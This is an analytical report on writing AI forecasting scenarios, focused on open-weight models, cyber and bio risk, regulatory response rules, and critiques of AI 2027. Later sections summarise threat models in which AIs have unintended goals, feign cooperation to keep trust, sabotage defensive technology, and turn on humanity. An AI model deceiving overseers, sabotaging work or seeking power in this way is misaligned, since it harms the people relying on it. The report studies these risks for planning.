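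Alexander thinks a reaction would come too late against a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win. With hacking, he expects billions of dollars of damage, a panic and then a ban, long before hacking could bring down the internet. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Non-state attackers have mostly been incompetent, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and governments to react to the first few deaths.

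His own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. To illustrate with invented numbers, if effectiveness doubled every four months, going from twice to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or three years. With an average of one attempt every five years, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−0.6), or about 55 per cent. With one attempt a year, it falls to 5 per cent.

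Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. More frequent attacks could make the argument hold, since they cut the chance of getting no warning from 55 to 5 per cent, but the increase in frequency is a guess. An attempt also has to be noticed to serve as a warning. If half of the yearly attempts fail without anyone learning of them, the chance of no warning goes back up to 22 per cent.

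A ban also takes time. If governments needed a year after the first attack to impose one, effectiveness would double three more times, so models eight times as dangerous could be public before the ban began.

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fit the first half of Alexander's prediction. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that the breach of Canada's export-permit system affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. AI-assisted attacks also disrupted the European Commission and Britain's welfare department. The attacks were serious but limited, and political leaders reacted quickly. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda.

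The link to open-weight models is less clear. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers in the European campaign used ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a language model through an attack, but such a program could also run on a closed model. The clearest evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

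China has come closest to the crackdown that Alexander predicted. It has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. However, an analyst they quote thinks Beijing regards these capabilities as strategic assets, so it might have acted even without any incidents. In the United States, much of the alarm has been about closed models that attacked other companies' websites during tests. Small incidents may well prompt governments to act, but not necessarily against open-weight models.

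### Separating the questions

In an April 2026 Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert argues that critics of open models make two mistakes. They assume that the gap between open and closed models will stay the same, and they treat a specific danger as a case against open models in general. Lambert expects the best open models to fall further behind overall, but he thinks they could stay closer in cybersecurity because there is plenty of public data for training models to write code.

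He therefore wants separate answers to three questions: whether open models keep up in cybersecurity specifically, how much defenders can fix with early access, and how to monitor or regulate that one capability if open models do keep up and defences remain weak.

The first question needs care because an open model can seem further behind at whole attacks than at a single skill, as in AISI's earlier tests. Later tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, seemed to show the same pattern. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. But when the security firm Irregular tested complete attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 3 of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded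 in 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Lambert also points out that besides the weights and the computing power, an attacker needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it on task. The harness is probably a weaker obstacle than he suggests. The enthusiasts in Decentralised Mayhem quickly build their own, and in real life attackers can already get ARTEX.

The second question is harder to answer because it depends on repairs that companies rarely publicise. Open models may help with those repairs. Metz describes in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in real networks. The experts in the article expect more attacks at first and better defences later, so a scenario that ends in 2028 might include the attacks but not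 the better defences.

Lambert notes that people raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but we can't infer much from it about far more capable models. He accepts that cyber abuse might eventually make it wrong to publish some models, and that openly available image generators have already made non-consensual deepfakes easy to produce.

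Some Chinese developers are now trying a narrower measure than a ban. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers may be able to restore the removed functions in an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, so the value of this approach depends on how much work and money that takes.

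## Scientific research and public institutions

So far, this report has discussed biology mainly as a danger. The same AI models could also help researchers develop vaccines. A scenario should specify how much sooner the vaccines would arrive and which public bodies would have to act first.

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* covers scientific research and public institutions in two scenarios that run to 2035. One, d/acc, takes its name from an idea of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that society should speed up technology but favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. His examples include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. In the d/acc scenario, progress in science, government and infrastructure comes from the bottom up, through technologies that help people coordinate while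 protecting their privacy.

The other scenario, Tool AI, limits what AI systems can do on their own. Developers build powerful systems, often for a single purpose, that assist people and leave the decisions to them. The scenario is a way to explore whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence.

### How Petrini and Erkers built the scenarios

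Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios. They interviewed experts, then revised the reports over several rounds of feedback. The Foresight Institute lists 13 contributors to each scenario. The d/acc contributors include Buterin, the economist Glen Weyl and Soham Sankaran of the vaccine company PopVax. The Tool AI contributors include the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind. None of the contributors endorsed the scenarios, which combine many people's views.

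Interviews are a good way to find out what a future would require, because a vaccine developer, for example, knows which steps are slow. Interviews are less useful for finding out whether that future would work, especially if most of the experts like the idea. Many of the 13 d/acc contributors build or promote the kinds of technology the scenario needs, and none is listed as working for a medicines regulator or a health service. However, the institute says it also spoke to decision-makers in institutions.

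Combining many views can also hide disagreements. If one expert expects a new vaccine to take two months and another expects eight, a scenario that uses the average, five months, represents neither view. It is better to include both estimates with the reasons for each.

The institute calls the scenarios "desirable, realistic futures", but also says they are starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". They therefore fall somewhere between plain scenarios and recommended futures. If nothing like d/acc exists by 2035, that won't show the idea fails, because governments and funders may never have tried it. A fair test would be whether the promised benefits followed in places that did try it, such as a country that invested heavily in open vaccine research.

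### Why cheap ideas don't speed up all research equally

AI can propose a thousand new drugs in an afternoon, but someone still has to make them and give them to patients. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow steps matter. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 40 per cent of the work in a ten-year project ten times faster, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, and the project takes a little over six years. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take six years.

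| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 40 per cent | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80 per cent | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Mathematics is probably near the bottom of the table, since most of the work is reasoning. A study of whether a diet prevents heart disease is near the top, because the researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. A scenario that applies a single speed-up to all of science is therefore hard to believe. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar point about defence. AI is speeding up some fields much more than others, while military planners are still buying aircraft and submarines meant to last until late this century.

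The formula also shows how much a laboratory loses by using an open-weight model instead of a better closed one. Suppose the closed model does its share of the work ten times faster and the open one five times faster. In a field where AI can help with 40 per cent of the work, the closed model gives a speed-up of 1.56 and the open one 1.47. Where AI can help with 95 per cent, the speed-ups are 6.9 and 4.2. A biology laboratory could therefore do nearly as well with an open model, but an AI company that relied on one would fall behind.

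### How much faster could a vaccine be?

Moderna's COVID vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States 342 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and testing the first doses | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
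| Large trial and authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days. If it had also made everything before the first injection ten times faster, *p* would be 65 ÷ 342, or 0.19, and the overall speed-up would be about 1.2. The vaccine would have arrived in early autumn, after about 284 days. That would have saved many lives, but calling it "ten times faster vaccines" would be very misleading.

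AI can do little to shorten the trials. Volunteers had their second dose four weeks after the first. The researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID in daily life to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The American regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the volunteers. AI could help choose places where infections were about to rise, analyse the results and draft the application to the regulator, but immune systems would take as long as before to respond to the vaccine.

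The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, but some can overlap. In 2020, manufacturers could start producing vaccine doses before the trials had finished because governments had promised to pay even if the vaccine failed. This saved months without speeding up any single step, so a scenario writer should ask which steps could overlap and who would bear the cost.

The other weakness is that Moderna's two days of design relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. Decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine. If AI found a design that worked, the main benefit would be having a vaccine at all, which a comparison of 342 days with 284 leaves out. AI could also raise the share of drug candidates that survive their trials. If that share rose from one in ten to one in five, a company would need an average of five candidates for each success instead of ten.

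More drug candidates can also mean longer waits for regulatory review. *How I Approach AI Policy* predicts that companies will announce large numbers of computer-validated drugs towards the end of the decade, but that Americans won't benefit because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will have a record backlog. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a regulator can review 50 drugs a year and applications rise from 50 to 100 a year, after four years 200 drugs are waiting and a new application takes four years to reach review.

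That mechanism is plausible, but the queue might form earlier, at the trials a drug must go through before the FDA considers it for approval. Companies would have to find patients and money for those trials. In a scenario where AI produces many new candidates, the first sign of trouble could be a shortage of trial volunteers. *How I Approach AI Policy* predicts that regulators will eventually break the backlog with a change that many people will call reckless. A scenario writer would have to specify that change and who has the power to make it.

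### What each pathway gives up

Tool AI's main claim is that society can do without more general systems. *Keep The Future Human* argues that Tool AI can give people almost everything they want without artificial general intelligence. It considers a system less of a problem if the system lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and great capability. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak.

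Amdahl's law gives a way to check the claim in a particular field. A narrow tool that does 20 per cent of the work 50 times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.24, while a general agent that does 40 per cent of it only ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of 1.56. The agent does more of the work because it can also plan experiments, order supplies and write reports. Tool AI would keep most of its benefit in fields where those jobs take little time, or where people would have to do them anyway. In software or mathematics, giving up agents could slow progress a great deal.

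Open-weight models make Tool AI harder to sustain. A developer can sell a closed model as a tool and refuse to let it run unattended, but anyone who downloads a general model can write software that turns it into an agent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, Aguirre, who contributed to the scenario, argues for limits on access, along with legal liability, external guardrails and international cooperation. Limits on access would conflict with publishing the weights of the most capable general models.

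The d/acc pathway is compatible with powerful open models only if defences are good enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of this, because defensive technologies would have to work well in every relevant domain. If there were five such domains, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of adequate defences, the chance of adequate defences in all five would be only 59 per cent. Some attackers, such as suicide terrorists, would also be hard to deter with threats of punishment.

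This is a strong objection if one failure could be catastrophic. It is weaker for ordinary crime, where good defences in three domains are much better than none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that defensive technologies may prevent some risks, but it also raises the possibility of using surveillance to prevent harm when advanced AI is widely available. That would be awkward for supporters of d/acc, who want infrastructure that protects privacy. A d/acc scenario should therefore specify what the police may look at after an attack, and who can stop them from looking at more.

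Some defences don't depend on a fast response. A hospital can install air filters years before an outbreak, and they work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has discovered. For d/acc, a dated target for installing filters would be easier to test than a claim about how quickly AI will invent the next vaccine.

In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers and her interviewer also discuss combining the two pathways. One combination would be to publish narrow scientific tools freely and restrict general agents, but an institution would have to decide which models count as narrow.

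### Writing a response rule

Scenarios often include a sentence such as "governments respond with new regulations". Readers can't test that, and it hides most of what determines whether the response works. A response rule replaces it with five statements:

- **Trigger:** the observable event that starts the response.
- **Body:** the organisation that responds, and the law that lets it.
- **Delay:** the time from the trigger until the response takes effect.
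- **Instrument:** what the body does, such as imposing a fine or a ban.
- **Reach:** whether the response affects weights that people have already downloaded.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are meant to help planners decide when to revise their assumptions, but a regulator would need tighter wording. Two companies could measure "substantially automated" research differently, and each would have a reason to choose the measure that kept it below the threshold.

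An invented rule for open-weight models might read: "If a government test finds that a model can complete a named simulated cyberattack in at least one of ten attempts, the regulator may delay publication of its weights by 90 days. It must decide within 14 days of the developer announcing the model."

Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so it would have met this trigger, but the rule wouldn't have applied if the trigger had been three successes in ten. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within ten days of unveiling the model, so a regulator that used its full 14 days would have decided four days too late. Moonshot is also a Chinese company, and neither the British nor the American testers could order it to wait.

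The rule would work better if a closed model's result started the clock. Call the delay *d* and the open-weight lag *L*. If a closed model sets off the trigger, the response is in force before an equivalent open model appears only if

*d* < *L*.

If the lag is 4 to 7 months, as on AISI's cyber tests, a regulator that already had the legal power could probably act in time, but a parliament that had to write a new law probably couldn't. If governments act only after a first disaster, as Scott Alexander expects, the weights of the model that caused it may already be public, and a ban on publishing weights would affect only later models.

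Triggers also go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI progress could make rules obsolete within months of taking effect. Until April 2026, every model failed against the simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into, and by December AISI was using a much better defended one. A response rule therefore needs to name someone who can replace the test without a new law.

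### What governments did in practice

A writer can use real cases to choose believable values for the delay and the reach. The American export controls of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but they led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from everyone. A scenario writer should therefore work out how companies would respond to a rule as well as what it requires.

The order could have this effect because both models were closed and Anthropic could switch them off. A similar order against a published Chinese model could stop American companies from hosting it, which would matter to the many users who can't run it themselves, but it would not affect copies on private machines abroad.

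The EU took 32 months to get from political agreement on its AI Act, in December 2023, to giving the European Commission the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, on 2 August 2026. That is between four and eight times the lag on AISI's cyber tests. The Commission's next response could be much quicker because it can now demand information, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover and require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

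The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but a capable open model can fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took just over half that many, despite its high score. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so a scenario shouldn't assume that it would ignore them. But designation requires a decision, which adds to the delay.

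Withdrawing a model also has limited effect once other people have copied its weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore concentrates on what open-weight developers do before release, such as adding safeguards, documenting the model and explaining its risks to users.

Governments can also repeal their own rules. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A scenario that runs to 2035 will include several elections in most democracies. If a rule in the scenario depends on an executive order, the writer should say what happens to that rule when the government changes.

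Some policies don't depend on controlling access to a model's weights, so they work the same way whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open model or a textbook. For example, Özcan and colleagues recommend tighter controls on sensitive biological databases, laboratory equipment and the materials needed to make weapons, as well as national teams that collect and analyse reports of AI misuse.

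### Releasing open weights in tiers

In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel proposed acting before publication through tiered release, in which developers would open a model only as far as they could show that it was safe. Government AI institutes would set the risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer would then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model met the standard.

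Most models would remain free for anyone to download, and developers wouldn't have to withdraw existing ones. If a frontier model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific benefits, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already control access in a similar way. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that wouldn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe enough, the developer would publish nothing.

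Letting vetted researchers download the weights is the riskiest part. If a thousand people have a copy and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After a leak, the model is in effect open-weight. A sandbox avoids this risk, but researchers who need to modify the model in unusual ways may find it too restrictive.

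Özcan and colleagues also want developers to build safeguards into the weights, for example by making them resistant to tampering or by removing dangerous knowledge ("unlearning"). They acknowledge that these methods are at an early stage. They also cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

A more basic objection is that the system binds only those who accept it. Özcan and colleagues concede that existing efforts are voluntary, and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In their example from 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability. The comparison isn't exact, because a general index doesn't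 measure the ability to help with weapons, but it shows that one developer's caution may achieve little.

If nine of ten developers follow the tiers, a dangerous open model still becomes available once the tenth can build one. Tiered release would then delay that model by the tenth developer's lag behind whichever of the other nine would have published first. A five-month delay could still give defenders time to repair important software. A scenario that includes tiered release should therefore specify the most capable developer likely to refuse and how far behind it is.

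Making the tiers binding would require a law in each country with a capable developer, or an agreement among those countries. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 shows how difficult agreement is. Its declaration had 64 signatories and endorsed open-source AI for the public, but neither the United States nor Britain signed it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the declaration didn't address problems specific to advanced AI.

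Tiered release fits Tool AI better than d/acc, because it lets a central body decide who counts as a trusted researcher. Özcan and colleagues ask whether most of the world could end up without access to the best models. Laboratories that mostly run slow experiments might lose little without them. A hospital or small country that needed the best model to defend its computers would lose much more, so a scenario should specify how they would apply for access and how long they would wait for an answer.

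## Writing the timeline, and answering it with a rival one

By this stage the writer has separate accounts of the economy, security, research and government, and putting them on one calendar often shows that they conflict. Suppose hospitals in the economic account move to a better open-weight model every year until 2030, while governments in the security account ban the publication of such models in mid-2028. The hospitals would then be limited to models published before the ban, so the writer has to lower the hospitals' projected savings for 2029 or explain where the upgrades come from.

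### One period at a time

Writing the story in order helps to catch such conflicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, and four co-authors wrote the project's *AI 2027* this way. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. That is a useful discipline, because a writer who has already settled on a catastrophe will tend to pick events that lead to one.

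For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those trends no longer hold in 2027, when AI in the scenario starts to greatly speed up AI research. For that period, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much faster AI would make the work. In an invented example, a step that would take people five years takes five months if AI speeds up the research 12 times. In the version where nobody slows down, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, can do all AI research by August and is superintelligent by December.

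Each milestone in this method sets the speed of the next, so an early mistake shifts every later date. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The Centre for Future Generations drafted its scenarios year by year, estimated the size of the largest training run in each year, and adjusted the estimates when events required it. In Decentralised Mayhem, for example, training runs grow faster than the trend in 2029 because developers hurry to build closed models that can deal with the cyberattacks. In the scenario where China invades Taiwan, they grow more slowly. Keeping these estimates next to the text makes it harder to accidentally write a chip shortage and a record training run into the same year.

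### Recording what each actor could do

For each period, the writer should note what each important actor knows, what it could do, and why it chooses one option over the others. The table does this for early 2027 in the scenario AI 2027. OpenBrain is a fictional American company, and Agent-1 and Agent-2 are its models.

| Actor | Options | What happens in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Release Agent-2 or keep it for internal research | Keeps it |
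| China's leaders | Steal Agent-1 in 2026 or wait for something better | Wait, then steal Agent-2 in February 2027 |
| The American president | Anything from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain | Adds security rules to its defence contract |
| Open-weight developers | Publish a rival to Agent-2, delay it or stop publishing | Nothing |

The first three rows come from the story. The last is an addition, for an actor who does nothing in the draft and would be easy to forget without a list. To avoid such omissions, the Centre had a rule that if it expected no powerful open-weight models in a scenario, it had to explain why in the text, for example because developers had stopped publishing them.

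Wargames can turn up options that a writer would miss. About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project has now run more than 30. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen the weights. The project considers this the last moment in its story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction, because governments would consider extreme moves after it.

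Most games end with superintelligence. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a third world war. These results don't give the probability of a war, because every game has the same starting position and designers. The published starting position also has no open-weight developer. Someone interested in open models could give that role to one player and have another play a criminal group that downloads the weights.

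### What reviewers can and can't catch

More than 100 people commented on drafts of AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations ran a more formal review with its 20 experts. It sent them a first draft in September 2024 and held feedback sessions that November, where it asked everyone general questions and asked specialists more specific ones. For instance, it asked biosecurity experts whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

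Reviewers can't comment on events that happen after they read the draft. Competitive Chinese models arrived after the November sessions and led the Centre to rewrite one of its Take-off endings. The Centre therefore published the new ending, which has more developers in more countries, without the same structured review as the rest. That ending is one of the most relevant parts of the set for anyone interested in open-weight models.

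Each project also drew on people who worked on the other. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, and Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the Centre's scenarios, commented on AI 2027. The Centre used AI 2027's estimates of available computing power as a ceiling for its own. If both projects expect something, such as AI that speeds up AI research, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent projects.

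### Where to split the story

A branch point is the dated event at which two scenarios with a shared past begin to differ. In AI 2027, it comes in late 2027, when OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model doesn't have the goals it was supposed to have. A co-author told Lawfare that in one branch the company slows down, investigates further and fixes the underlying problem, while in the other it applies a superficial patch and keeps going. The team wrote the second branch first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

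The Centre used the same opening for several scenarios until a distinctive event separated them. For example, a huge training run in 2027 disappoints in A Bright Winter and succeeds in Decentralised Mayhem.

These branch points have different uses. OpenBrain chooses whether to slow down, so readers can use that split to identify which decision to argue about. A disappointing training run isn't anyone's choice, so readers can use that split to prepare for both results and find out early which one they are getting. A writer who changes a decision and a fact at the same moment won't know which one caused the different ending.

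### Plan A, a timeline that recommends

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote AI 2027, explains the rules of the story in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The writers stipulate that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. Readers should therefore ask whether the other countries would react as described. In the project's view, China would accept a deal, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

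Under the deal, both countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when models are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend years using those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

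Plan A gives everyone access to AI but seems to leave no room for open-weight models at the frontier. The models run in the monitored data centres, and people all over the world can use them. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that frontier companies must open-source their algorithms and provide access to their models. The weights have to stay in the data centres, because the plan's safety depends on containing the AI. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. The plan is also meant to keep AI progress reversible, and publishing weights can't be undone.

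Alexander accepts that if ordinary university hardware could train a dangerous model, governments that don't trust each other could no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few machines. Publishing the algorithms might make this happen sooner, which is a weak point in the arrangement. The plan would be easier to assess if it included a date for the last open-weight release and explained what happens to the copies people already have.

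One reader of the announcement pointed out a missing option. If voters come to hate and fear AI companies, the American government might take them over, and candidates would compete to promise it. A list of actors and options should include possibilities like this one, and a critic could write a rival timeline to show the omission.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates reasons the plan would not achieve its authors' goals from reasons it would destroy things the critic cares about. A rival timeline can help with the first kind of objection but can't settle the second, because two people may agree about everything that would happen and still disagree about whether they want it.

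### The open models missing from AI 2027

In an essay whose title begins *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*, Andrew Dickson (2025) complained that AI 2027 and similar scenarios treat open models as if they had vanished, without saying who got rid of them or how. He supports open-source software in general and doesn't want governments to regulate open models today.

Dickson exaggerates slightly when he says that open models don't appear in AI 2027 at all. In early 2026, an open-weight model matches or beats Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model a few months earlier. But he is right that open models play no part in the later story. Their absence is especially odd after July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheap closed model called Agent-3-mini. Testers find that it can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon, and the government believes that terrorists who got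 hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. AI 2027 doesn't describe what happens when somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

Dickson gives three reasons why open models aren't safe to ignore even if they lag behind. Their risks are harder to control, and they reach people with much worse intentions than the executives and officials in AI 2027. They could also be more dangerous if the leading companies slow down, because that would delay what he calls the superintelligent AI policeman.

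Kokotajlo replied in the comments that open models before 2028 aren't good enough to make a super-virus on their own, and that few groups want one. He said he would worry a lot more if Dickson could show him, for example, ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lack only the know-how that AI could give them. He also dismissed Dickson's worry about drone assassinations, saying an assassin can fly the drone by hand or use a tiny image-recognition model.

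Dickson then applied a one-year lag for open models to the scenario's own dates. In February 2028, a model called Safer-3 can plan the release of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which could probably destroy the biosphere. By February 2029, almost anyone could get such plans from an open model. Dickson asked why the scenario doesn't mention this, given that the same capability terrified Safer-3's developers a year earlier.

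Kokotajlo answered that a year is a long time in AI and that, during an intelligence explosion, it is "so long that it means irrelevance". He thought a minor lab might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though the obvious risks might stop it. By then, large numbers of superintelligent AIs would be working in the economy and the armed forces. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably find any terrorists who tried to build a weapon. If terrorists released mirror life anyway, the AIs would know how to stop the organisms or limit the harm. Kokotajlo said twice that he wasn't confident of this. He invited Dickson to write his own version, as a three-page summary of an imaginary 100-page scenario that branches off from AI 2027.

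Alexander makes the same argument more briefly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Open models are a year or two behind closed ones, and the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two, so when closed models pass human level, open ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. He adds that once AI gets good at hacking, companies like Meta and DeepSeek will come under pressure to stop publishing.

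### How much depends on the lag

Dickson asked for research supporting the claim of irrelevance. Kokotajlo replied that it follows from how fast AI improves in the scenario, and referred him to the project's forecasts. But those forecasts allow for progress five times slower. If going from a good research engineer to superintelligence took five years, a model one year behind would be most of the way there when the leading model reached it. So a model a year behind would be irrelevant at the scenario's speed, but not at every speed its writers consider plausible.

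The size of the lag matters just as much. Both men assumed about a year, while measurements from 2026 suggest about six months. The table applies both lags to the dates in AI 2027.

| Closed model | In AI 2027 | Open equivalent after 6 months | Open equivalent after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, nearly as good as the best hackers | February 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Agent-3-mini, can guide amateurs to a bioweapon | July 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
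| Safer-3, can plan mirror life | February 2028 | August 2028 | February 2029 |

In the timeline, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 if nobody slows down. If open models lag by 12 months, the open equivalent of Agent-2 appears in February 2028, when Kokotajlo's army already exists. If they lag by six months, it appears in August 2027, before Kokotajlo's army exists to help. Dickson's case is therefore stronger in 2027 than in 2029, the year he argued about.

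His date for mirror life is less reliable, because the lag probably wouldn't stay at one year. By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. An open developer working at today's speed would need a year to repeat one week's progress. Even if an equivalent of Agent-2 tripled the developer's speed, as Agent-2 does for OpenBrain, repeating that week would take four months. To stay exactly one year behind, open developers would need the same acceleration a year later, and probably similar computing power.

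Copying can be much cheaper than inventing, though. One commenter on Dickson's essay recalled that after the first "reasoning" models appeared, other developers reproduced the technique within months, some for less than $5,000. One very small model became competitive with frontier models at school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, although it remained terrible at everything else. If the next big advance is just as easy to copy, the lag could shrink during an intelligence explosion. Scenario writers should specify whether the advances driving their scenario are ideas that anyone can reuse or depend on huge data centres.

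Kokotajlo's protective army also has to be on people's side. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings of AI 2027 as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the extinction ending, the superintelligent AIs turn on humanity. They might catch terrorists for a while to keep people's trust, but scenario writers can't count on them to protect anyone. Kokotajlo's answer to Dickson works best in the slowdown ending, where the AIs do what their developers want.

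### Buterin's reply

In July 2025, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted on LessWrong an essay by Vitalik Buterin, titling it *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and commented on it point by point. Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than in AI 2027, but he accepted its timeline for the sake of argument and disputed the ending, in which AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

Buterin argued that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest could at least fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. A biological attack would still be terrible, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

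He wanted these defences to be spread out and mostly passive, because a hostile AI could take over any system a central power used to watch everybody. Kokotajlo also preferred passive defences where feasible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

His main objection was that nobody would be left to build the defences. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies and their AIs buy, absorb or crush their competitors. Friendly AIs that were six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI it could trust, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

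Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thought being six months behind in ability might matter little, because factories, robots and filters all take years to roll out, both for an AI trying to seize power and for its opponents. But how much a six-month lead matters depends on the contest. In hacking, it could decide the outcome overnight, whereas in fitting air filters, it would still leave most buildings without them.

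Abram Demski raised a more basic problem. All the defensive technology in this world would come from AI, and the best AIs would be allied with each other. If an air filter stood in the way of their plans, they could design a bad one or fail to invent it at all. Having more AI companies might not help, since they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

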